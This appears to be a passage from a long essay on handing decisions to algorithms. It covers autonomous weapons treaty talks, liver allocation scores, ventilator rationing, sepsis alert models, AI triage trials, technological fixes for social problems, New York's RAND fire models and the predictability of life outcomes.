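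The definition of the weapons matters more for Lavender and Maven. The 2025 drafts covered systems that select and engage targets without a human user intervening. A system that requires an officer to approve each target falls outside that description, even if the officer spends 20 seconds on it and checks only that the target is a man. A treaty on these lines could ban weapons that select their own targets without restricting an approval process that rejects almost nothing. The existing laws of war still apply to both, including the duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

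The treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The treaty has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and that negotiators spent the last night arguing over a few words and finished after four in the morning.

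They gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement". The UN secretary-general, however, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed negotiations a month earlier.

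Some observers and former officers want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, where no single country could block them. Governments banned anti-personnel mines this way in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and Israel joined neither treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would leave out several of the countries most likely to build such weapons.

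## Medical scores that decide who is treated first

Hospitals can test software in a way armies rarely can. They see thousands of similar patients, usually learn within days or months who survived, and can compare a rule's predictions with a doctor's on the same cases. Nearly everyone also agrees that fewer deaths would be better. Medicine should therefore have the strongest case for delegating decisions to software.

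### Rules against clinical judgement

The psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical rules in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). The predictions were ones that researchers could check later, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The clinician weighed the facts in his head, while the rule applied fixed weights derived from earlier cases. Meehl found about twenty such studies, and the rule did at least as well as the clinician in all but one. Clinical psychologists reacted with "hostility and disbelief", according to Daniel Kahneman, quoted in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*.

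In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies from medicine, psychology and other fields that compared clinicians' predictions with those made by rules. The rules clearly did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in eight, while the other 65 were nearly tied. On average the rules were about 10% more accurate. The mean effect size was roughly 0.12, which is small by the usual conventions. Experienced clinicians did no better against the rules than inexperienced ones, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person.

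Part of the explanation is that rules are consistent. Lewis Goldberg showed this in *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), with clinicians who diagnosed patients from a personality test. He built a simple formula to imitate each clinician, using only that clinician's past judgements. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they always gave the same answer to the same facts.

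Clinicians can predict more accurately than a rule when they know something that the rule leaves out. Meehl's example was a man who goes to the cinema every week. A rule would confidently predict that he will go tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will predict better. In most of the eight studies that favoured clinicians, the clinicians had more information than the rule did.

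Diagnosis is a partial exception within medicine, perhaps because a doctor at the bedside sees much that a short checklist omits. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded from limited evidence that diagnostic prediction rules are rarely better than clinical judgement. Usually one method missed fewer cases and the other raised fewer false alarms, so the better choice depended on which error was worse.

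A 10% gain is worth having when a hospital can apply the rule to thousands of patients at almost no cost. The research supports delegating a prediction to a rule when the relevant facts are available and there are many past cases to base the rule on. It provides much less guidance on what a hospital should predict or how it should use the prediction.

### The MELD formula for livers

When a donated liver becomes available in the United States, a computer not only makes predictions about the patients who could receive it but also ranks them. Surgeons can only accept or refuse the offer for their own patient.

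Before 2002 the ranking of liver transplant patients depended on broad categories of illness and, within each category, on waiting time. The categories were based partly on doctors' impressions of fluid in the abdomen and mental confusion, and partly on whether the patient was in intensive care. A hospital could therefore raise a patient's priority by moving him to an intensive care bed. Jason Snyder's *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (2010) found that hospitals with more local competitors cut their use of these beds when it no longer raised a patient's priority.

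In February 2002 the country adopted MELD, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic had developed it to predict survival after a procedure that relieves pressure in the veins around the liver. The original formula needs three blood tests:

MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin is a waste product that a healthy liver clears, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine rises when the kidneys fail. Bilirubin and creatinine are in milligrams per decilitre. For a patient with values of 3.0, 1.5 and 1.2, the calculation is:

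| Test | Value | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bilirubin | 3.0 | 3.78 × ln 3.0 = 4.15 |
| INR | 1.5 | 11.2 × ln 1.5 = 4.54 |
| Creatinine | 1.2 | 9.57 × ln 1.2 = 1.74 |
| Constant | | 6.43 |
| Total | | 16.87, rounded to 17 |

Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of a test value adds a fixed number of points, 6.6 for creatinine but only 2.6 for bilirubin. The system treated values below 1 as 1, so that no test could subtract points, and capped the score at 40.

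The MELD score predicted early death well. In *Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) and Allocation of Donor Livers* (2003), Russell Wiesner and colleagues tested it on 3,437 people waiting for a liver. Within three months, 1.9% of those with scores below 9 had died, compared with 71% of those with scores of 40 or above. When a randomly chosen patient who died was compared with one who survived, the patient who died had the higher MELD score 83% of the time, compared with 76% for the older score that relied on doctors' impressions. This measure, called the area under the curve or AUROC, is 50% for a random ranking and 100% for a perfect one.

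Waiting-list deaths fell after 2002, by 3.5% according to an analysis of the first year and by about 15% according to a 2007 review by Patrick Kamath and Ray Kim, who helped develop the score. New registrations fell by 12%, because patients no longer gained anything by joining early, and the number of donated livers rose. These changes make it hard to isolate the formula's effect, but deaths did not rise when doctors lost some of their influence over the ranking.

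The United States has since replaced the formula twice. In 2016 it added blood sodium, because low sodium is common in advanced liver disease and predicts early death. If the patient with 17 points had a sodium level of 130 instead of a normal 137, the new score would be 22. In 2023 the country adopted MELD 3.0, which added albumin, a protein made by the liver, and gave women an extra 1.33 points. Women tend to have less muscle and so produce less creatinine, which made their kidneys look healthier than they were. They had been less likely than men to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting. With normal sodium and albumin, the patient in the table would still score 17 if male but 18 if female.

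MELD 3.0 improved overall accuracy only slightly, with the AUROC rising from 0.862 to 0.869 in its developers' tests. It mainly benefited women. A formula can therefore look excellent on average for years while treating a large group of patients unfairly.

People still make many of the decisions around the score. MELD does not measure the risk that liver cancer will spread, so officials give cancer patients extra priority under separate rules. They seem to have given too much, since *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* reports that cancer patients still do better than others on waiting times, transplant rates and death rates. *International Perspectives on Pediatric Split‐Liver Allocation* notes that neither MELD nor its paediatric version accurately reflects children's risk of death.

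### Britain's five-year limit

MELD puts the sickest patients first. It does not account for how long they would live after a transplant, so a liver can go to someone too ill to gain much from it. *Liver transplantation in elderly patients* describes this as a risk of futile transplants when nobody sets an upper limit on severity.

Since March 2018, Britain has instead offered most livers from donors after brain death to the patients whose lives a transplant would extend most. Researchers simulated this approach alongside allocation by need and by survival after a transplant. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that it reduced deaths on the waiting list and saved the most years of life. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the Transplant Benefit Score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to estimate how many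 days the patient would live over the next five years with this liver and without it. The score is the difference between the two estimates.

Critics say that the five-year limit disadvantages younger patients. A 30-year-old may gain decades from a transplant, but the score counts at most five years. Older patients are also more likely to die soon without a transplant, so they tend to gain more within those five years.

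Anthony Attia and colleagues measured this in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (2024), using records of 1,808 patients from Edinburgh's transplant unit along with synthetic data. Standard scores rated the younger and older patients as equally ill. The benefit score gave very different results, shown here as medians:

| Age | Predicted days without a transplant | Predicted days with one | Benefit score |
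| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25–49 | 861 | 1,573 | 706 |
| 60 and over | 263 | 1,599 | 1,317 |

Suppose, using invented figures, that a typical younger patient would live 25 years after a transplant and a typical older one 12. With the same predictions for life without a transplant, the younger patient would gain about 22.6 years and the older one 11.3. Counting years gained over whole lifetimes would reverse the order without any change in the medical facts.

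Attia and colleagues also doubted the predictions themselves. Follow-up was limited, and waiting-list data can mislead because many of the sickest patients receive a liver and leave the list, so nobody observes how long they would have lived without one.

NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, defends it by pointing to its results. Elisa Allen and colleagues, several of whom work there, reported in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024) that survival after joining the list had improved since the change, and that survival after transplants had not worsened. Attia and colleagues accept that short-term deaths on the list fell and that death rates became more equal across ages. So the older patients who now receive more livers were themselves at a disadvantage before the change.

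That is a good reply to the claim that the scheme has cost lives overall, but a weaker one to a 30-year-old who spends an extra year seriously ill, or to anyone who thinks years beyond the fifth should count. More data could improve the predictions, but someone still has to decide whether a liver should go to the person closest to death, the person who would gain most within five years, or the person who would gain most over a lifetime. Moor wanted people to keep making decisions about basic values, and people made such a decision here when they chose the five-year limit.

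### Plans to ration ventilators

In early 2020, hospitals feared that COVID-19 would leave them with too few ventilators. Many American rationing plans relied on SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, which rates the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys from 0 to 4 each, for a total of 0 to 24. Doctors had created it to describe how ill a patient was, not to choose between patients.

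In a widely copied plan by Douglas White and Bernard Lo (2020), a patient got one point for a SOFA score below 6, two for 6 to 8, three for 9 to 11 and four for 12 or more. The plan added two points for a disease that substantially shortened life, or four if the patient would probably die within a year anyway. People with totals of 1 to 3 came first, then those with 4 or 5, then the rest. A previously healthy patient with a SOFA score of 10 would have three points and be in the top group, while a less acutely ill patient with a score of 7 and serious heart disease would have four and be in the middle group. Under New York's older plan, doctors would also reassess patients after two and five days, and could take a ventilator away from someone who wasn't improving.

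SOFA predicted COVID-19 deaths poorly for a score used to decide who is treated first. Robert Raschke and colleagues (2021) tested it on 675 ventilated patients and found an AUROC of 0.59, only slightly better than chance (0.5), while age alone reached 0.66. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* reports that age also predicted deaths better in a broader group of 2,648 COVID-19 patients.

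*Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (2025) reports that, among 7,660 critically ill patients at 22 hospitals, each extra decade of age raised the risk of death as much as an extra 2.6 SOFA points did. On that estimate, a 75-year-old with a SOFA score of 4 and a 35-year-old with a score of 14 were about equally likely to die. White and Lo's plan would have given the 75-year-old one point and the 35-year-old four. Adding age improved the predictions, but it would also have ranked people lower for being old, which many people consider unfair and which American law restricts.

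Disabled people objected that the plans would devalue their lives. Alabama's 2010 plan listed people with severe intellectual disability as unlikely candidates for a ventilator, and the state dropped it in April 2020 after a federal civil-rights investigation. SOFA has a similar but less obvious problem because it rates brain function with a coma scale that includes speech. Someone who has never been able to speak could start with two points for brain failure even when healthy. Later settlements with other states required doctors to adjust for this kind of disability.

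The racial objection to SOFA combines two problems. First, Black patients were more often severely ill when they reached hospital, so even a perfectly accurate score would have put more of them in low-priority groups. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* found that Black patients at Yale's hospitals had higher odds than white patients of scoring 6 or more. Second, SOFA was inaccurate. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) found that, among 95,549 intensive care patients, Black patients died less often than white patients with the same score. One possible reason is that high creatinine raises the score, and creatinine tends to be higher in Black patients. This difference was also the reason for the race adjustment that American laboratories have since dropped from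 their kidney function formula.

Better statistics could fix the inaccuracy, but hospitals would still have to decide whether to give lower priority to people who are sicker partly because they had worse care or harder lives. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* shows the combined effect of both problems in 498 intensive care patients whom staff scored in advance during a surge. Black patients were nearly twice as likely as other patients to be in the lowest priority group.

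Hospitals seem to have rarely used the plans for their main purpose. New York never put its ventilator guidelines into force, even at the worst of its first wave. Idaho and a few other states later declared crisis standards, which mostly meant stretching staff and beds. There is little evidence that any American hospital refused or withdrew a ventilator because of a SOFA score, although informal rationing would be hard to detect. Most of the evidence of harm therefore comes from simulations. The simulations still matter because hospitals in a real shortage would have had little time to discover that the score was weak.

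### Two warning systems for sepsis

Unlike a rationing score, which ranks patients against each other, a warning system sends alerts to busy nurses and doctors, who have to decide whether each one justifies a visit to the bedside. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a natural target for these systems because early treatment can save lives and the first signs are easy to miss.

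Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital records software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It gave each patient a new score every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only about 12% of those involved sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, far below Epic's own figures.

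Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The two sides defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise about when sepsis began.

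Timing matters because the model's inputs included antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model could look accurate by detecting that suspicion. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) cites later figures of 87% when the model could use data from the whole stay, 63% when it used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53%, close to a coin toss, with data from before a blood culture. The model did worst before anyone suspected the disease, when an alert is most valuable.

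Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the other system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), and nurses and doctors helped shape it. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* gives its alert figures.

| | Epic, first version | TREWS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where tested | One hospital, 38,455 stays | Five hospitals, 469,419 encounters |
| Alerts | In 18% of stays | 31,591, or about 7 per 100 encounters |
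| Sepsis cases caught | 33% | 82% |
| Alerts that were right | About 12% | 38% of those that staff evaluated |
| Effect on deaths | Not measured | Fewer deaths when staff confirmed the alert promptly |

The columns are not directly comparable, even though TREWS's results look much better. At the staff's request, this version of TREWS alerted only after a sign of organ damage appeared, so its task came at a later stage and was easier. Its 38% is the share of evaluated alerts that clinicians confirmed as sepsis, and the alert may have influenced their opinion. By contrast, the Michigan team checked Epic's alerts against separate criteria.

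The evidence that TREWS saves lives comes from Roy Adams and colleagues (2022), who followed 590,736 patients in five hospitals. They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone gave antibiotics. After they adjusted for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. The researchers did not assign patients at random, and every hospital had the system, although the 2026 commentary calls the study a trial. Patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly may also have had more obvious sepsis or less busy nurses. The study is decent evidence that prompt attention helps, but weaker evidence that installing TREWS reduces deaths.

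Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. The new version did better at all four, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, up from between 0.65 and 0.84. The 2021 results are therefore out of date as criticism of Epic's current model. However, in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version.

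The alerts remain a burden for staff because most flagged patients do not have sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had it. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within the next 12 hours. The model ranked patients most accurately at MetroHealth in Cleveland, but a smaller share of flagged patients had sepsis there than in Oregon because sepsis was less common. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients without realising it.

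*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the new Epic sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.86 when researchers judged each hospital stay as a whole, but only 0.62 when they judged each prediction separately, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Nurses deal with alerts one at a time, so the second figure is closer to their experience. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan switched off the first version's alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

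On 30 April 2026 the FDA (2026), which regulates medical devices in the United States, cleared a sepsis device from Bayesian Health, the company that grew out of the Johns Hopkins research behind TREWS. The company calls it the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. The FDA cleared the device because it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which is a lower standard than proof that it saves lives. The FDA's description of this type of device, which Innolitics (2026) reproduces, rules out using it as the sole factor in judging whether a patient has sepsis.

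### What trials of urgent care have found

Better predictions help patients only if staff respond and the response works. Randomised trials can test both, and *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) reviews two trials of sepsis alerts. In an American emergency department, an alert to doctors and pharmacists cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients also spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 without the alert. At a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%. Of the sepsis studies in the review, only the non-randomised ones reported fewer deaths.

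A larger trial of a much simpler rule reported fewer deaths. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, Yaseen Arabi and colleagues (2025) introduced alerts in random order to 45 wards in Saudi Arabia, with about 60,000 patients. The rule used only breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts. This is better evidence than exists for most sophisticated models, and it suggests that getting staff to respond can matter more than a more sophisticated prediction.

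Before-and-after comparisons can easily make an alert look more effective than it is, because hospital death rates may be falling anyway. *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025) studied 718,000 patients in English hospital groups. The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after the groups introduced sepsis screening, but once the researchers allowed for existing trends, the reduction was significant in only two of three groups. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) describes a warning system that appeared to reduce deaths, but the estimate became too uncertain to interpret after researchers added a comparison group. It also includes a randomised study that found no material effect on sepsis outcomes.

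Triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency, has less evidence. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (2025) found only six studies, most of them observational. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) later reported a trial that randomly assigned 18,000 adults at an Istanbul hospital to AI-supported triage or one of two standard methods. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with AI than with one standard method, and complications fell from 10.25% to 4.42%.

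Those effects are surprisingly large for a change in the order and speed of treatment. The study has one author and comes from one hospital, so other hospitals should repeat it before anyone relies on the figures. If they found effects even a quarter as large, withholding such a system would be hard to justify.

Language models are at an earlier stage. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, tested several on the records of 39,375 past patients in Thessaloniki. A test on old records can measure whether a model agrees with staff decisions or later outcomes, but not whether patients would have done better with the model's help, since nobody's treatment changed.

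The best evidence that AI can save lives in urgent care comes from a narrower task, warning doctors about patients at high risk of death. Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial in Taiwan with 15,965 patients, in which software read heart tracings and issued these warnings. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients had died in the group with warnings and 4.3% in the group without, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. Doctors still chose the treatment, so the trial supports letting software look for patients in danger. A hospital that also wanted software to choose the treatment would need a separate trial.

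## More computing power as an answer to social problems

The heart warnings in Taiwan could save lives because a doctor nearby could act on them. A school warned about a pupil, or a city given a map of its fires, may be able to do much less. Yet people have hoped since the 1960s that computers would relieve problems such as failing schools, burning neighbourhoods and poverty.

### Weinberg's technological fix

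Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965, according to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018). The term means a technical measure that relieves a social problem without changing the conditions that cause it. Weinberg meant it as praise, but critics now use it as an insult.

In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) argued that social problems are harder than technical ones because solving them means persuading many people to behave differently. Building an atomic bomb took relatively few decisions once President Roosevelt had decided to go ahead. Weinberg therefore looked for inventions that would make persuasion unnecessary, or at least easier. A woman decides once to use a contraceptive coil but has to decide every day to take the pill. Desalination would give California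 more water without requiring people to give up their lawns. Safer cars would protect drunk drivers sooner than a campaign could persuade them to drive sober.

The car example has held up well. Charles Kahane, a statistician at the American road safety agency, estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved about 613,000 lives in the United States since 1960. But Congress had to pass a law in 1966 before the government could set safety standards, and many drivers ignored their seat belts until states required them. The water example has held up less well. Weinberg expected huge nuclear desalting plants on dry coasts within 10 to 20 years, but desalination spread mostly without reactors.

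Weinberg conceded to his critics that technological fixes are "incomplete and metastable", that they tend to replace one social problem with another, and that technology would never replace social reform. His main claim was that these fixes buy time for reform. An institution can also use that time to avoid reform, which was Weizenbaum's complaint about the banks.

### Why a child cannot read

Weinberg mentioned in passing that cheap computers could improve primary teaching without anyone having to improve the teachers first. In his 1985 interview with ben-Aaron, Weizenbaum attacked this idea because people began with the computer and then asked what it was good for in schools. He called it "a solution looking for a problem". Weinberg had also noticed that people start with a solution and then look for a problem, but he saw some good in it. He doubted that Americans would have worried so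 much about running out of energy if they hadn't had nuclear power as a neat answer.

Weizenbaum wanted to begin by asking why Johnny can't read. Johnny may come to school hungry because the breakfast programme has ended, or live somewhere so violent that reading seems irrelevant. His class may be too large and his teacher underqualified. Asking why these conditions exist leads to poverty, and to a country that ranks education well below the military. Weizenbaum thought that flooding schools with computers let people feel they were helping without facing these causes. He insisted that the question would remain even if the computers raised reading scores.

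That last claim is true but proves less than he wanted. A hungry child who has learned to read is better off than one who hasn't, and the school can still campaign for breakfasts. Whether computers do teach children to read is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what the computers are used for. *Technology and Child Development* (2017), by Julian Cristia and colleagues, studied a programme that gave laptops to children in rural Peruvian primary schools, and found no detectable effect on their scores in mathematics or language. *Disrupting Education?* (2019), by Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian, reported a much better result. A lottery offered some pupils in Delhi free places at after-school centres, where software tested what each child knew and set work at that level. After four and a half months, the lottery winners were well ahead of the losers in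 mathematics and Hindi.

Many of the Delhi pupils were years behind the curriculum, and a teacher with one textbook and a large class could not teach each one separately. The software addressed this problem. The Peruvian laptops did not address any identified reason for the children's low scores, which is close to what Weizenbaum warned about.

### Problems that people define differently

Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber, a city planner, gave a more general reason for doubt in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called most public policy problems "wicked", meaning that they resist definition. A chess player knows what counts as winning, but a planner who wants to reduce street crime has to decide whether it comes from too few police, too many guns, bad laws or a lack of opportunity, and the explanation she chooses largely determines the remedy. Planners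 also never reach a point where they can call such a problem solved, and they can't run the experiment again if a new motorway turns out to be a mistake.

Someone has to define "best" before software can search for the best option. More computing power lets the software compare more options, but it doesn't show whether that definition is right.

Rittel and Webber probably separated social problems too sharply from well-defined technical ones. Large social problems often contain smaller ones whose goals people agree on, such as getting a fire engine to a burning building quickly. Solving one of these can do a lot of good, but it can also lead a city to treat the small problem as the whole problem. This is the main criticism of the fire models that New York used in the 1970s.

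### New York's fire models

Fire alarms in New York rose from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while the fire department's resources barely grew. Some fire companies, each a crew with an engine or a ladder truck, answered nearly one alarm an hour all year round. These figures come from *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004), a sympathetic history by two specialists, one of whom had helped build the models it describes. Mayor John Lindsay hired the RAND Corporation, a research organisation best known for its military work, and together they set up the New York City-RAND Institute.

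Many people expected RAND to recommend a modern communications system. The researchers decided that it mattered more where the companies were stationed and how many went to each alarm. They spent months cleaning up punch cards, rode along to fires and wrote an elaborate simulation. But the models that influenced the closures most were simple ones. The main formula estimated the average travel time in a district:

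travel time = *k* × √(*A* / (*C* − *U*))

*A* is the district's area, *C* is the number of companies stationed there, *U* is the average number busy, and *k* depends on how fast the companies drive. Another model estimated the trip from each firehouse to each alarm box to find which firehouse closure would add the least delay.

Suppose two districts have the same area. The busy one has ten fire companies, with four out on calls, and the quiet one has four, with one out. Closing a company raises the average travel time by 10% in the busy district (√(6/5)) but by 22% in the quiet one (√(3/2)). The formula therefore makes closing a company look less harmful where there are more companies, and New York had put more of them where there were more fires.

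In November 1972 the fire department disbanded six of its 375 companies, permanently moved seven others and began sending fewer companies to alarms that seemed less serious. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* put the savings at over $5 million a year. The city then entered a budget crisis, and the mayor's office asked for more closures. By 1978 the department had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded ten of the companies, by Green and Kolesar's count.

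### Whether the models burned the Bronx

The Bronx lost nearly 303,000 residents in the 1970s, and 38 of its census tracts lost at least half of their homes. Penguin Random House, which published Joe Flood's book *The Fires* (2010), says that fires displaced more than 600,000 people across New York City, and blames all of this on a withdrawal of fire protection based on RAND's models.

The most detailed criticism of the models is by the epidemiologists Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, who have campaigned against the closures since the 1970s. Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, an excerpt from their book, make three main objections:

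- **The models measured the wrong thing.** They minimised the time to reach the alarm box, when what mattered was deaths, injuries and destroyed homes. In a crowded tenement it could take another ten minutes to get water on the fire. One of RAND's own researchers, Edward Ignall, asked in a memo what a minute of response time was worth and proposed using damage records to find out.
- **The data were poor.** RAND timed about 2,000 trips by 15 units. Eleven of the units were in Lower Manhattan, none was in the Bronx, and none was an engine.
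- **Averages hid the worst nights.** RAND used an average for peak hours, but never the lowest availability that a district might face.

The example above shows why the last objection matters. If eight of the busy district's ten companies are out, rather than four, closing one reduces the number available from two to one. The average trip then becomes 41% longer, rather than 10%. On such a busy night, a small fire can spread before anyone arrives.

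The modellers can fairly defend the quality of their data. *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances* reports that traffic and the hour of day had only minor effects on speed, and researchers later confirmed the travel-time model in other cities. RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* also began to answer Ignall's question. The share of fires in non-fireproof buildings that were already serious when a company arrived typically rose by about 5% for each extra mile. If that is a relative increase, as the wording suggests, a few extra blocks made little difference to a typical fire, but this average leaves out the nights when no company was free.

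Green and Kolesar's main defence is that the mayor's office had already decided to make cuts, and the models found the ones likely to do the least harm. They add that many other considerations, some openly political, affected the choice. The Wallaces published their criticism in a research journal in 1980. The modellers replied in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, complaining that the Wallaces were repeating old allegations in response to a paper that barely mentioned New York. In *Some Lessons on Operations Management Model Implementation*, Kolesar (2012) still presented the project as high-impact and looked for the reasons for its impact.

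Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe, writing as a member of fire chief John O'Hagan's family, goes further in her rebuttal, *“The Fires...” by Joe Flood*, saying that RAND was not in the room when the department made its decisions. That is hard to reconcile with RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974), which says that recent changes in the number and location of fire companies were partly based on its analysis.

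Wolfe is more convincing on the numbers. Flood wrote that one census tract had 836 buildings in 1970 and nine in 1980. The census counted 836 *homes* there in 1970 and 1,009 in 1980. Civilian fire deaths in the city peaked at 310 in 1970, before the closures, and fell to 245 in 1975. She also points out that the Bronx gained ten fire companies and lost only five between 1965 and 1977. But the department opened many new companies in the late 1960s under pressure from the firefighters' unions, and the closures took some of that help away while the number of fires was still rising.

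Comparing blocks that lost a fire company with similar blocks that kept theirs would settle the matter, but nobody seems to have done it. Alarms had been rising sharply for years before the first closure, so RAND cannot have caused the crisis. The closures may well have made it worse in some places, because the department removed companies from districts with many fires based on a measure that nobody had properly tied to damage. The publisher's claim that the models explain the whole crisis goes far beyond the evidence.

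Neighbourhoods and the firefighters' union sued to stop the closures, and Green and Kolesar write that the models helped the city win by giving its decisions a strong analytic basis. The Wallaces complain that officials had called the models too complicated for citizens to understand, although the hardest mathematics in them was a square root.

### Four explanations of the fires

People at the time disagreed about what the problem was, much as Rittel and Webber would have expected. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, President Nixon's adviser on urban policy, used alarm figures from RAND in 1970 to argue that fires were a sign of "social pathology" in the slums, and that many were more or less deliberate. The same year, Charles Kirby, the fire chief for the South Bronx, blamed bad housing and poor sanitation, and asked for a senior fire officer to sit on the city's housing agencies. The Wallaces blame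 the loss of fire companies.

According to Temple University (2025), the historian Bench Ansfield argues in *Born in Flames* (2025) that landlords set the most destructive fires for the insurance money. Metropolitics' *The Burning of the Bronx* retells one case from the book, in which a landlord bought a building for $5,000, insured it for at least 50 times as much and hired a handyman to burn it down. Another historian, Daniel Immerwahr, doubts that landlords were behind most of the arson, according to Social Policy.

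If Moynihan's explanation of the fires is right, the remedy is policing or, as he notoriously suggested about race in general, a period of "benign neglect". The remedy is repairs if Kirby is right, more fire companies if the Wallaces are right, and different insurance rules if Ansfield is right. The travel-time formula took the number of fires as given, so it could not help anyone choose between these remedies.

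RAND's researchers found one measure that might have helped without any closures. The department kept the same number of companies on duty around the clock, although alarms peaked sharply in the evening. The researchers worked out several ways to match crews to demand, but the firefighters' union successfully opposed them all. The city failed to reach an agreement even though it had the information.

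### How well anyone can predict a life

A fire department can forecast roughly how many alarms a district will have, but predicting what will happen to one family is much harder. Matthew Salganik and colleagues organised the best test of this, the Fragile Families Challenge, and reported it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020).

The organisers used a study that had followed thousands of American children born around 2000, many to unmarried parents. Researchers had visited the families repeatedly up to the child's ninth birthday and recorded almost 13,000 variables about them. The organisers gave this material to 160 teams, along with some of the results from age 15, and asked them to predict the rest. The six outcomes were the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family suffered material hardship or was evicted, and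 whether the main carer lost a job or took job training.

They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average every time. The best entries reached only about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model using four variables picked by an expert did nearly as well. The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to each other than to what happened, and they tended to be wrong about the same families.

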